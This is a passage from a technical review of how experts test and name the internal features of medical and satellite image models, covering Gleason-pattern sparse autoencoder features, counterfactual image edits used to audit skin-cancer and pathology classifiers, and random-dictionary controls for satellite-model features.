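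Mittmann and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to three or more people, to measure how far pathologists agreed that a structure was present anywhere on a core. Kappa averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. For some structures, kappa depended heavily on which pathologists were in the group. For comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland), it ranged from −0.05 to 0.85 among groups of three.

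Pathologists agreed less on where a structure was. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, 88% to 95% of the marked tissue was marked by only one of the three pathologists. The prostate grader has no named features for the last three structures. Single cells and glomeruloid glands were also among the rarest structures, but compressed glands appeared on more cores, so disagreement was probably a more important reason in their case.

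Mittmann and colleagues kept pathologists' disagreements in their training data. If two pathologists marked a spot as cribriform and one marked it as poorly formed, the model was trained to predict two thirds cribriform and one third poorly formed. The usual alternative, keeping only the majority label, would have discarded the 13.6% of tissue without one. The team measured how well each approach's predicted Gleason patterns overlapped with the annotations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally. With the same standard training objective, models that learned structures from the full range of opinions scored 0.63, and those that learned them from majority labels scored 0.17.

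Even so, their best models could not predict comedonecrosis, glomeruloid glands or single cells with confidence. At least one pathologist had labelled 55% of the comedonecrosis area as solid groups of tumour cells. A model trained on these outlines can learn that pathologists disagree, but not which of them is right.

### How the Gleason study gave 69 features their names

Zafeiriou and colleagues began with a sparse autoencoder that they had trained on 4,048 prostate biopsies. They then used outlines on 812 of Mittmann and colleagues' cores to connect features to structures. In simplified form, the software predicts the share of pathologists who marked a structure on a given square as

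predicted share = σ(g₁w₁z₁ + g₂w₂z₂ + … + g₂₀₄₈w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + b)

Here z is the strength of each feature, w is its weight, b is an offset, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Each g is a gate, also between 0 and 1, that controls whether that feature contributes to predicting the structure. Most gates start open, and training penalises open gates, so a gate tends to stay open only if its feature improves the prediction. A feature is given the structure's name if its gate is above 0.5 after training.

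The autoencoder keeps learning during this step, so its features also change to fit the outlines. This helps to build a grader with readable parts. But the 69 features then partly reflect the pathologists' list, and an autoencoder trained without the outlines might not contain them.

For each structure, Zafeiriou and colleagues added up its named features to make a map of the tissue. They tested each map only on cores outlined by pathologists whose work was not used to train it. The AUC in the table is the probability that a square marked by at least two of the three pathologists scores higher on the map than a square marked by one or none. The last column gives the number of features that match their own structure more strongly than any other.

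| Structure | Named features | AUC | Range over seven runs | Features that match it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 of 17 |
| Cords of tumour cells | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 of 12 |
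| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 of 5 |

The feature counts add up to more than 69 because structures can share features. Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords, and all three belong to Gleason pattern 5. The map for solid groups is accurate, but most of its features would be better described as "pattern 5" than as "solid groups". An accurate map therefore doesn't guarantee that each feature in it has the right name.

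Four of the seven runs came from the same pretrained autoencoder, and three came from autoencoders trained independently. Five of the maps were about equally accurate in every run, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the individual features were the same. The comedonecrosis map, built from the fewest features, was much less stable.

The cribriform map also worked on biopsies from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.85. Among patches that all contained pattern 4, where the map had to separate cribriform glands from similar structures, the AUC was 0.79. A network that Zafeiriou and colleagues trained directly on the outlines scored 0.82 and 0.75, but the test included only 31 slides and the differences are well within the statistical uncertainty.

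The maps can also conflict with the network's grade. On 143 cores, a combined map for pattern 5 had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 against five pathologists' outlines, while the grading network's pattern 5 score had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.69. The network was trained on biopsies, which look different from cores. The map could help a pathologist find pattern 5 that the network had missed, but it would not explain the network's grade there.

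### A scanner that changes the grades

Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the grades on new equipment using 339 biopsies that another group had scanned on three machines. Up to three pathologists had graded each biopsy. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. On the Leica scans, the system's kappa with the three pathologists was between 0.75 and 0.80, and the pathologists' kappa with each other was between 0.75 and 0.84. Results on a Grundium scanner were similar. On a Hamamatsu scanner, the system's kappa fell to 0.66 and 0.63 with the two pathologists who had graded nearly all the slides.

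All three pathologists put one biopsy in Grade Group 5, the most severe. The system also assigned Grade Group 5 when it used the Leica and Grundium scans, but it assigned Grade Group 4 when it used the Hamamatsu scan of the same tissue.

The named features' share of the total activation in tumour tissue also fell, from 38% on the Leica scans to 31% on the Hamamatsu scans. But the average number of active features and the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those two figures would have missed the problem. A comparison network that directly used the foundation model's vectors lost accuracy in even more of the tests, so Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect that the problem arises before the autoencoder. Because nobody outlined structures on these biopsies, the study can't show whether the names were less accurate on the Hamamatsu scans.

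### What happens without the named features

A good match between a feature and an outline doesn't show that the grade depends on the feature. To test whether it does, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for one pattern to zero before the grading network received them, then counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often.

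| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in squares assigned to the pattern | Change with 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

These figures come from 100 test slides. On all 506 test slides, removing the named features reduced the calls by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9%.

The grades depend on the named features, and the gap between the named and random sets is too wide to be due to chance. However, the random features were active as often as the named ones, but not necessarily in the same places. Named features made up 42% of the activation in tumour tissue and 12% elsewhere, while many of the random ones may respond mainly to healthy tissue. A stricter control would remove unnamed features that are as active in tumours as the named ones.

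The results also depend on the names being right. Removing the five comedonecrosis features reduced pattern 5 calls by 65%, but much of this effect may come from removing evidence of cords, because most of the five also belong to cords and only one matches comedonecrosis best. The drop therefore may not mean that the network relies heavily on dead tissue.

About half of the pattern 4 calls survived, and Zafeiriou and colleagues offer several explanations: pattern 4 is the broadest of the three; it includes glomeruloid glands, which have no named features; and the network also uses other unnamed features as evidence for it. They deliberately left those features in the grader so that it would not lose evidence that has no name in the outlines yet.

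It is unclear how much each explanation contributes. Glomeruloid glands were rare on the cores, so they probably account for only a small part of the surviving calls unless they are much more common in biopsies. Incomplete names for poorly formed and fused glands may matter more. The map for these glands was among the least accurate, and pathologists agreed only moderately about poorly formed glands. The outlines may have been too inconsistent to keep open the gates of some features that the network uses for such glands.

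The network may also assign pattern 4 partly because it finds no evidence of pattern 3. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, pattern 4 calls rose by 52%. If so, some tissue could keep the pattern 4 label even after all the named pattern 4 features are removed.

### Can people tell what a feature is and where it is active?

Pathologists' outlines show whether experts agree about structures, but not whether they could understand a feature from examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday photographs and people recruited online. The SAE features came from six vision transformers, two trained on labelled photographs and four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP).

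Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate it, heat maps of where it is active, and an image generated to activate it. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The software scored each click by ranking the heat at that point against the rest of the photograph, scaled so that average heat scores 50 and the hottest point scores 100. Other participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

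| Model | Click score (chance = 50) | Similarity between people's descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Trained on labelled photographs, larger | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located these features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. This supports the worry that in feature-first naming someone can confidently name a feature they have misunderstood, so an expert's confidence is a poor substitute for a test on new images.

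The features of all four foundation models were harder to understand than those of the older model of similar size. Performance on other tasks did not explain the differences between models. People did better with models whose features are active in small, well-defined areas. This could be a problem for tissue and satellite images, where many features describe the whole image. For example, a pathologist might easily recognise "dense cellular architecture" but have no particular place to click.

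Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older kind of test, in which people see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, probably because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out the wrong answer. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier scored these two models at 83% and 80%. The second model's score is about 26 points above its baseline, compared with 23 points for the first.

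Multiple-choice tests of labels, including the one in which MedGemma chose among five descriptions of a feature, may have a similar weakness. Asking for a click or a free description avoids it, but free descriptions are hard to score in specialist domains. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to check whether each description fitted the images. For tissue images, they would need a pathology model or other pathologists, who might disagree too.

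### How many concepts can people use?

People can use only a limited number of concepts at once, even when every name is right. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people recruited online explanations of a scene classifier, each with a list of concepts, and asked them to mark the ones they could see in a photograph. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the explanation used 8, and 56.8% when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Some published explanations are longer. One uses 37 concepts, including "sconce" and "ottoman", to explain why a model classified a photograph as a bedroom.

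The explanations also did little to help people predict the model's output. They were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 60.0% with example photographs instead, but individual results varied so widely that this difference means little. Pathologists may cope with more concepts in their own field, since they use the terms every day, but we can't tell how many from these participants.

Grouping features gives people fewer things to keep track of. Zafeiriou and colleagues' system displays six maps instead of 69 features, and six is probably well within what people can manage. They leave it to a future study to test whether pathologists grade better with the maps.

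Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, "bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet" or "shower". If a model recognises the room more reliably than its contents, it may not be using the contents to recognise the room. Pathologists likewise agreed more about Gleason patterns than about the structures that define them. Part of that difference arises because each pattern includes several structures, so two pathologists can choose different structures but still agree on the pattern. Pathologists who accept a system's grade may therefore still dispute the structures it gives as the reason.

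## Can edited images show what a model relies on when words are missing?

A counterfactual image is an edited version of an image that changes a model's output while altering as little else as possible. If a classifier scores a mole as benign and an edited copy as malignant, something in the edit must have caused the change. Software can make the edit without having a word for it, so the method avoids the tool gap. An expert still has to see what differs between the two images, but comparing a nearly identical pair is easier than naming a feature from the images that activate it most, which requires finding what many different pictures have in common.

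Meissen and colleagues generated similar pairs to help a language model write labels for single features. In the studies below, experts look at the images themselves, and most of the edits are meant to change a classifier's final output.

### How a generator learns to edit for a classifier

The founding study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), used an improved version of a 2020 technique called explanation by progressive exaggeration. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

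The technique trains an image generator in a loop with the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. The classifier f gives each image a score from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), and the software divides this range into ten bins numbered 0 to 9. The generator G takes an image x and a bin number c, and returns an edited image G(x, c). Training gives it three goals:

1. The edited image should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that it cannot tell apart.
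2. The classifier's score should land in the requested bin, so f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05. Bin 9, for example, asks for a score of about 0.95.
3. The edit should be reversible. If x started in bin c, then moving it to another bin c′ and back should restore it: G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the score.

The generator minimises a weighted sum of the three errors:

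loss = L_real + L_score + 3 L_reverse

The 2020 version gave reversibility a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until people could see the edits.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator so that it compares edited images with real images of every kind. The older one compared them with real images that had received a similar score, which could lead the generator to add anything that usually accompanies melanoma, even if the classifier ignores it. To test for this, they trained a classifier on images without any red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. With the older discriminator, the generator altered the dot, which could have misled an auditor into thinking the classifier relied on it. With the new discriminator, the generator left the dot unchanged.

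For each photograph, the team generated a "benign" and a "malignant" version and compared them with each other instead of with the original. This is safer because a generator can leave traces on everything it makes. Suppose it always blurs fine hairs. Someone comparing the malignant version with the original would see a darker mole and fewer hairs, and might conclude that the classifier treats missing hair as a sign of cancer. Both generated versions have equally blurred hairs, so they differ only in the colour of the mole. The comparison can't remove a side effect that occurs in only one direction, such as redder skin whenever the generator darkens a mole.

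### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, the team trained one generator for dermoscopic images and another for ordinary clinical photographs, ten in all. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

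The researchers screened the images before anyone interpreted them. Software kept a pair only if its two images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists then independently looked for visual faults, such as marks resembling water droplets, and either could reject an image. A photograph had to pass for all five classifiers, so that everyone compared the same lesions. Of the 889 clinical photographs, 92 passed. Together with 100 dermoscopic images, they gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The findings therefore come from photographs that all the generators could edit well, which may not be typical.

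Two dermatologists on the research team reviewed the pairs independently. The software shuffled the pairs and hid which classifier each came from and which version was "malignant". For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded what differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add to it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

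The most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The darker lesion usually received a higher malignancy score, and dermatologists also treat dark pigmentation as a warning sign. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to the number of colours in the lesion.

The edited images also differed in the skin around the lesion. More prominent skin grooves lowered the scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm. Brown spots there raised some classifiers' scores and lowered others'. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of dermoscopic pairs. The pink tint often covered the whole image, as it would if the lighting or the camera's colour balance had changed. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing these background properties as common diagnostic signs. An auditor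 with only a list of diagnostic terms would probably not have looked for them, although each is easy to describe.

The team used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each dermatologist and each classifier agreed on which image looked more malignant. They generally agreed, but kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. On these images, darker lesions lowered its score. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both types of image, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts can't replace testing accuracy. The kappas don't show whether the two dermatologists saw the same differences, and the frequencies of those differences are averaged across the two.

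DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images with ordinary software. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm, although the dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC. How often a difference appears in the pairs therefore doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score. The team could not check most other differences this way, because no tool could reliably change a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

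### Changing one attribute at a time

An edit by progressive exaggeration can combine every change that helps to move the score. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, separated these changes with StylEx, a generator developed at Google. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and test it on new images. If it predicts well, the images must contain a signal worth explaining.
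2. Train StylEx to rebuild the same images from a compact code. Training penalises a rebuilt image if it looks different from the original or changes the classifier's output, so StylEx has to preserve even subtle details that the classifier uses.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's style settings separately and measure the effect on the classifier. The software keeps a setting, called an attribute, if it often changes the score by more than 0.15 and does so in a consistent direction.
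4. Show a panel of experts how images change as one attribute rises and falls. The panel describes the change and suggests why it might help the classifier.

They applied this to eight tasks. The classifiers predicted cataracts, low haemoglobin and high long-term blood sugar from photographs of the outer eye; high blood pressure, smoking and sex from photographs of the retina; and abnormality and race from chest radiographs. AUCs ranged from 0.70 for blood sugar to 0.97 for abnormal radiographs.

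The panel included clinicians, machine-learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use technology. The table gives some of its interpretations.

| Prediction | Change that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching towards the centre of the lens | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
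| Abnormal radiograph | Darker image | Possibly confounding, since portable machines used for sicker patients vary more in exposure |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably a result of who stayed in the screening programme |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a sign of gland disease, to be investigated |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and the opposite of what earlier research suggested |

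The eyeliner example shows why the panel needed more than clinical knowledge. According to Lang and colleagues, the engineers first described the attribute as eye makeup. A clinician pointed out that women wear makeup more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner was changing, and the social scientists asked whether the pattern would hold for other eyeliner colours or darker skin. The panel could name the attribute, but they needed to discuss it to work out why it helped the classifier.

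The pale ring around the cornea was more puzzling. The ring becomes more common with age, and blood sugar also tends to rise with age, so the clinicians expected a thicker ring to raise the score. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested that its older patients were relatively healthy, because the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. Plots of the data supported this explanation.

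These examples probably make the attributes look easier to understand than they are. The software found 42 attributes across the eight tasks, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose those 15, partly because the change was easy to see and medically plausible. That selection would tend to exclude patterns in a discovery gap, which experts may not find plausible. Lang and colleagues also found attributes that experts could not clearly describe or explain, even when an animation made the change visible.

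### Diffusion models for tissue and radiographs

Both of these studies used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. Many newer tools use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image in small steps. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, point out that diffusion models train more stably and produce better images. Their tool, MoPaDi, turns a tile of tissue into a vector z of 512 numbers and moves it towards another class:

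ẑ = z + α · 512 · d

Here d is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, and α sets the step size. The diffusion model draws the new tile from ẑ and a noise pattern it recovers from the original tile, which helps preserve details unrelated to the edit. MoPaDi also works when only the patient has a label; it then edits the five tiles on a slide that contributed most to the prediction.

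Žigutytė and colleagues used edited images to examine a classifier for microsatellite instability, a genetic property of some bowel cancers. Edits towards high instability removed glands and added mucus and immune cells, which fits what pathologists know about these tumours. Three other classifiers, built on different foundation models, also gave the edited tiles higher scores, so the edits are less likely to exploit a quirk of one model. But all the classifiers were trained on data from the same patients, so they could share a shortcut.

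In a blinded test, four raters mistook 41.7% of MoPaDi's tiles for real ones. In the survey on microsatellite instability, pathologists ticked features on a prepared list instead of describing the changes freely, as the dermatologists had, so it could confirm known signs but was poorly suited to finding new ones. More surprisingly, some lung cancer tiles that the classifier called adenocarcinoma after editing still had features typical of squamous cell carcinoma, so the classifier may give priority to other features.

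In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) extended edits from single tiles to whole slides. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 141 million tiles from 32 cancer collections. For each target class, their software picks an SAE feature strongly associated with the class and moves selected tiles towards that feature's typical pattern. A diffusion model draws the result in overlapping windows, which reduces visible seams. The feature doesn't need a name because example tiles are enough to define it.

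The software edits the tiles that the classifier weights most heavily first, and measures how many must change before the prediction changes. In one prostate task, which involved changing the prediction from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5, editing about 1% of the tissue tiles raised the target score above 0.9. For head and neck cancer, the score for the virus HPV passed 0.5 only after half the tissue had changed.

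Six pathologists reviewed 30 SCALE cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 58 of 60 assessments (96.7%), they judged that the edited image fitted the target class better than the original. In 55 of 60 (91.7%), they found SCALE's image more plausible than those of two simpler methods. One of those methods often left visible seams and the other often produced artefacts, so the comparison doesn't show that SCALE's images would pass as real.

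Qin and colleagues also explain how a mismatch between changes in the score and changes in the tissue could help an auditor. If the score changes a lot but the tissue does not change meaningfully, the model may rely on a shortcut such as stain intensity. If the tissue changes as a pathologist would expect but the score stays the same, the model may not use the features the pathologist considers decisive.

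*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) uses diffusion to create healthy-looking mammograms. An experienced radiologist often gave both the edited and the real images middling scores for realism, so some apparent faults in the edited images may come from the source images. The researchers did not compare a classifier's predictions for each original and its edited version, so the study gives little evidence about what the classifier relies on.

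*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) used an older method without diffusion to edit three-dimensional scans. Its edits lowered the average score for 77 positive CT scans from 0.24 to 0.15, while negative scans averaged 0.05. The software changed only a block of slices at a time, which may be one reason the edits removed only about half the difference between positive and negative scans.

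### When one edit changes several things

In clinical photographs, darker skin around the lesion raised the malignancy score, most noticeably for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because an image generator may change both together. Either would be a serious problem, but the remedies would differ.

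StylEx reduces this mixing by changing one setting at a time, though a single setting can still control several properties that usually occur together. Žigutytė and colleagues instead measured how much of each edit's effect came from staining. They made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue structure and the edited colours, and the other with the edited structure and the original colours. The contribution of the stain is then

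stain effect = ½[(s_colour − s_original) + (s_edited − s_structure)]

where each s is the classifier's raw score for the named image. The structure effect is the same formula with s_colour and s_structure swapped. Suppose the original scores −4, the colour hybrid −3, the structure hybrid 3 and the full edit 5. The stain effect is ½(1 + 2) = 1.5 and the structure effect is ½(7 + 8) = 7.5, which add up to the total change of 9.

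In the real data, edits towards high microsatellite instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, with a median structure effect of 7.4 and a median stain effect of 1.1. Žigutytė and colleagues treat this split between structure and stain as approximate, because software cannot perfectly separate colour from structure. The split also groups all structural changes together, so it can't show whether glands or immune cells mattered more.

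In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) start by choosing a property to change rather than a target prediction. Their diffusion model takes a map of where five types of cell should be and 16 numbers that describe the shape and texture of the nuclei and the colour of the image. They generate two images from the same noise, changing only one setting, such as the size of the nuclei. After other software confirms that the requested change appears in the image, they measure how the model under study responds. Because both images are generated, any flaws they share should largely cancel out.

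This gives a clearer answer about each property but covers fewer of them. An auditor can test whether larger nuclei raise a risk score, but cannot use the tool to find a pattern that its settings leave out. Edits guided by the classifier can show such a pattern, though perhaps mixed with others. The two approaches therefore work best together, with the tool used to test whatever the classifier-guided edits suggest, as DeGrave and colleagues did for colour.

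When Qin and colleagues edited a single SAE feature, the images often had faults or unrelated changes. Moving many features towards a typical pattern gave better images, but then the edit no longer tested one feature alone.

### Patterns that the generator cannot draw

If a pattern never appears in the edited images, the classifier may ignore it, or the generator may be unable to draw it. The older generator for progressive exaggeration, for example, failed to reproduce fine hairs. DeGrave and colleagues improved it and then found that hair affected several classifiers, which they might have missed with the older generator. When they retrained one of their generators from scratch, the main differences between the benign and malignant images stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the differences came from chance variation in training, but generators of the same design may fail to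 draw the same patterns.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods use one black box to explain another. Their alternative, which has no generator, starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that it labels diseased. It then identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough to produce that label. Finally, it shifts the pixels in a small area of the healthy image step by step towards those values, and enlarges the area if the label doesn't change. On brain MRI scans and photographs of skin lesions, this changed predictions with smaller edits than the generators needed.

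An edited image may not look like any real disease. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in an audit, because a meaningless patch that turns "healthy" into "diseased" exposes a weakness that a realistic generator could hide. That is a good reason to run such a test, but a patch that no scanner would produce may reveal little about which patterns the classifier uses in ordinary scans, so realistic edits are still needed.

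Another way to avoid a separate generator is to use a diffusion model as the classifier. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and selects the diagnosis with the smallest reconstruction error. The same model can redraw a chest radiograph with less fluid around the lungs. This helps developers building a new system, but auditors usually have to examine the classifier a hospital already uses.

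### Changes nobody notices and scenes without an opposite

Experts can miss the decisive change in an edited image. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a visually subtle change may have a large effect on the model's score. They also warn that human biases may keep experts from noticing patterns peculiar to a model, even when they can describe what they see in their own words. Software measurements can help, but only with features the software's developers chose to include. In MoPaDi's edits, for example, cell-detection software found changes in the average brightness of nuclei, which supported the impression that some edits reproduced colour differences between hospitals.

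An auditor could also count the pairs in which the score crosses the decision threshold but the experts report no difference. The count would give a rough idea of how much of the model's behaviour the experts' descriptions leave out. These pairs would also be good candidates for further tests, so discarding them as failures would be a mistake.

Properties of a whole scene, such as the open water in Meissen and colleagues' satellite images, pose a different problem because they have no clear opposite. The medical studies mostly avoid it because the classifier supplies an alternative, such as benign instead of malignant.

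A land-cover model has many classes, so an auditor could compare a lake with any of several alternatives. Editing the image until the model classifies the lake as cropland would show only how the model distinguishes lakes from cropland, and a comparison with ice might show something else. The auditor could also edit a growing share of the scene, as Qin and colleagues did with slides, to find out how much water must be present for the model to classify it as a lake. Neither approach identifies what to compare an unnamed feature inside the model with, because such a feature has no list of alternative classes.

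## How can a feature be tested when nobody can name it?

Researchers can test a feature without naming it because it still has a strength on every image and a direction inside the model. They can check whether its strength follows a map or a laboratory measurement, whether it responds when someone changes the sample in a known way, and over what distances it varies. They can also retrain the autoencoder to see whether the feature comes back, and remove the feature to see whether the model's output changes.

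Each of these checks produces a number that is hard to interpret without a control. In the satellite study by Benson and colleagues, a dictionary of random directions did as well as a trained one on two of the three criteria.

### Comparing satellite features with maps

Benson and colleagues trained SAEs on both AlphaEarth and Tessera. They sampled 210,000 squares of land around the world, each 640 metres wide, and collected 17 published data products for comparison. Fourteen are the maps mentioned earlier, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups. The other three give vegetation height, elevation and grassland productivity, and do not count towards the matching score.

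They used three criteria:

1. **Reconstruction.** With the same number of active features per pixel, a better SAE leaves less of the variance in the model's vectors unexplained.
2. **Spatial scale.** Some features change from field to field and others only between distant regions. For each distance h, the software averages ½(z − z′)² over pairs of pixels that lie h apart, where z and z′ are the feature's strengths at the two pixels. It then divides by the feature's overall variance. The ratio rises towards 1 as h grows, and the distance at which it reaches 0.63 is the feature's correlation length.
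3. **Agreement with maps.** The AUC here is the probability that the feature is stronger on a random pixel of a class than on a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half. A feature matches a group if its AUC for any class in the group is at least 0.65. An AUC of 0.35 or less also counts, because a feature can mark a class by being silent on it.

Of the trained features in active use on AlphaEarth, 80% matched no group and 8% matched exactly one. That total of 88% is about the same as in a control with random, fixed directions, where 89% of the features in active use matched at most one group.

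In the control, the feature directions were random, and only the encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, could learn. There is no reason to expect random directions to stand for concepts, so the matching score can't show that the trained directions do.

### Why a random dictionary scores well

Suppose a feature is active on a share p of the pixels in a class and silent everywhere else. If we compare a random pixel of the class with a random pixel outside it, the feature is stronger on the first with probability p. Otherwise it is silent on both, which is a tie. The AUC is therefore

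AUC = p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 + p/2

To reach 0.65, the feature must be active on 30% of the class (p = 0.30). But about 16 of each SAE's 1,024 features are active on each pixel, so an average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels.

For example, suppose forest covers 30% of the land (an invented figure) and an average feature is active only in forest. The feature is active in 0.016/0.30, or about 5%, of the forest pixels, so its AUC is about 0.53. It counts as matching nothing, even though it responds only to forest. It could reach an AUC of 0.65 only for a class that covers about 5% of the land or less. Most features in any dictionary this sparse will therefore match no group, and few will match several.

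This also means that the 80% of features without a match may still be meaningful. Such a feature may respond to part of a class, to something the maps leave out, or to nothing a person would recognise. Measuring what share of a feature's active pixels belongs to each class would help. The forest feature above would score 100% for forest. Random directions might also score well, so this measure would need the same control.

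Spatial scale did not distinguish the trained dictionary from the random one either. The median correlation length was 20 to 33 kilometres for the trained features and 23 kilometres for the random ones, compared with 1,240 kilometres for AlphaEarth's original dimensions.

Training did improve other results. The 88% above comes from a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first fifth of the features must also reconstruct the vector on their own. The table also includes a trained BatchTopK SAE, which has the same design as the random control.

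| AlphaEarth, about 16 active features per pixel | Trained, Matryoshka | Trained, BatchTopK | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that match at most one group | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Map classes, of 159, that some feature separates with an AUC of at least 0.60 | 146 | 140 | 129 |
| Variance left unexplained | 3.0% | 2.7% | 22% |

On Tessera, training reduced the unexplained variance from 47% to 8.4%. The difference in map classes covered is smaller and comes from single training runs. AlphaEarth's original dimensions covered more classes (151) than any of the SAEs. Benson and colleagues also measured whether the places that activate a feature look alike. The trained dictionaries did better than the random one, but on AlphaEarth the random one achieved 83% to 87% of their improvement over a feature that is equally active everywhere.

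The idea for this control comes from work on language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with several partly random ones, including a version whose directions could shift only slightly from their random start. On a measure of how well automatic labels predict a feature's activity, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On a test of whether editing features can change one fact in the model without changing others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. So even a precise effect on the output doesn't prove that training found the right features.

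Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the directions a model uses, either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The lower error on AlphaEarth shows that the trained dictionary fits the data better than a random one, but not that its directions are the ones the satellite model uses.

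### Two possible uses on satellite data

A feature that matches only part of a class might reveal a subtype that nobody has mapped. To explore this, Benson and colleagues took three features active mainly on woody vegetation and looked up the climate of the 2,000 squares where each was strongest. For one feature, 80% of the squares had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. The third was strongest in drier places, with 39% of its squares in a hot semi-arid climate and 24% in a tropical savanna climate.

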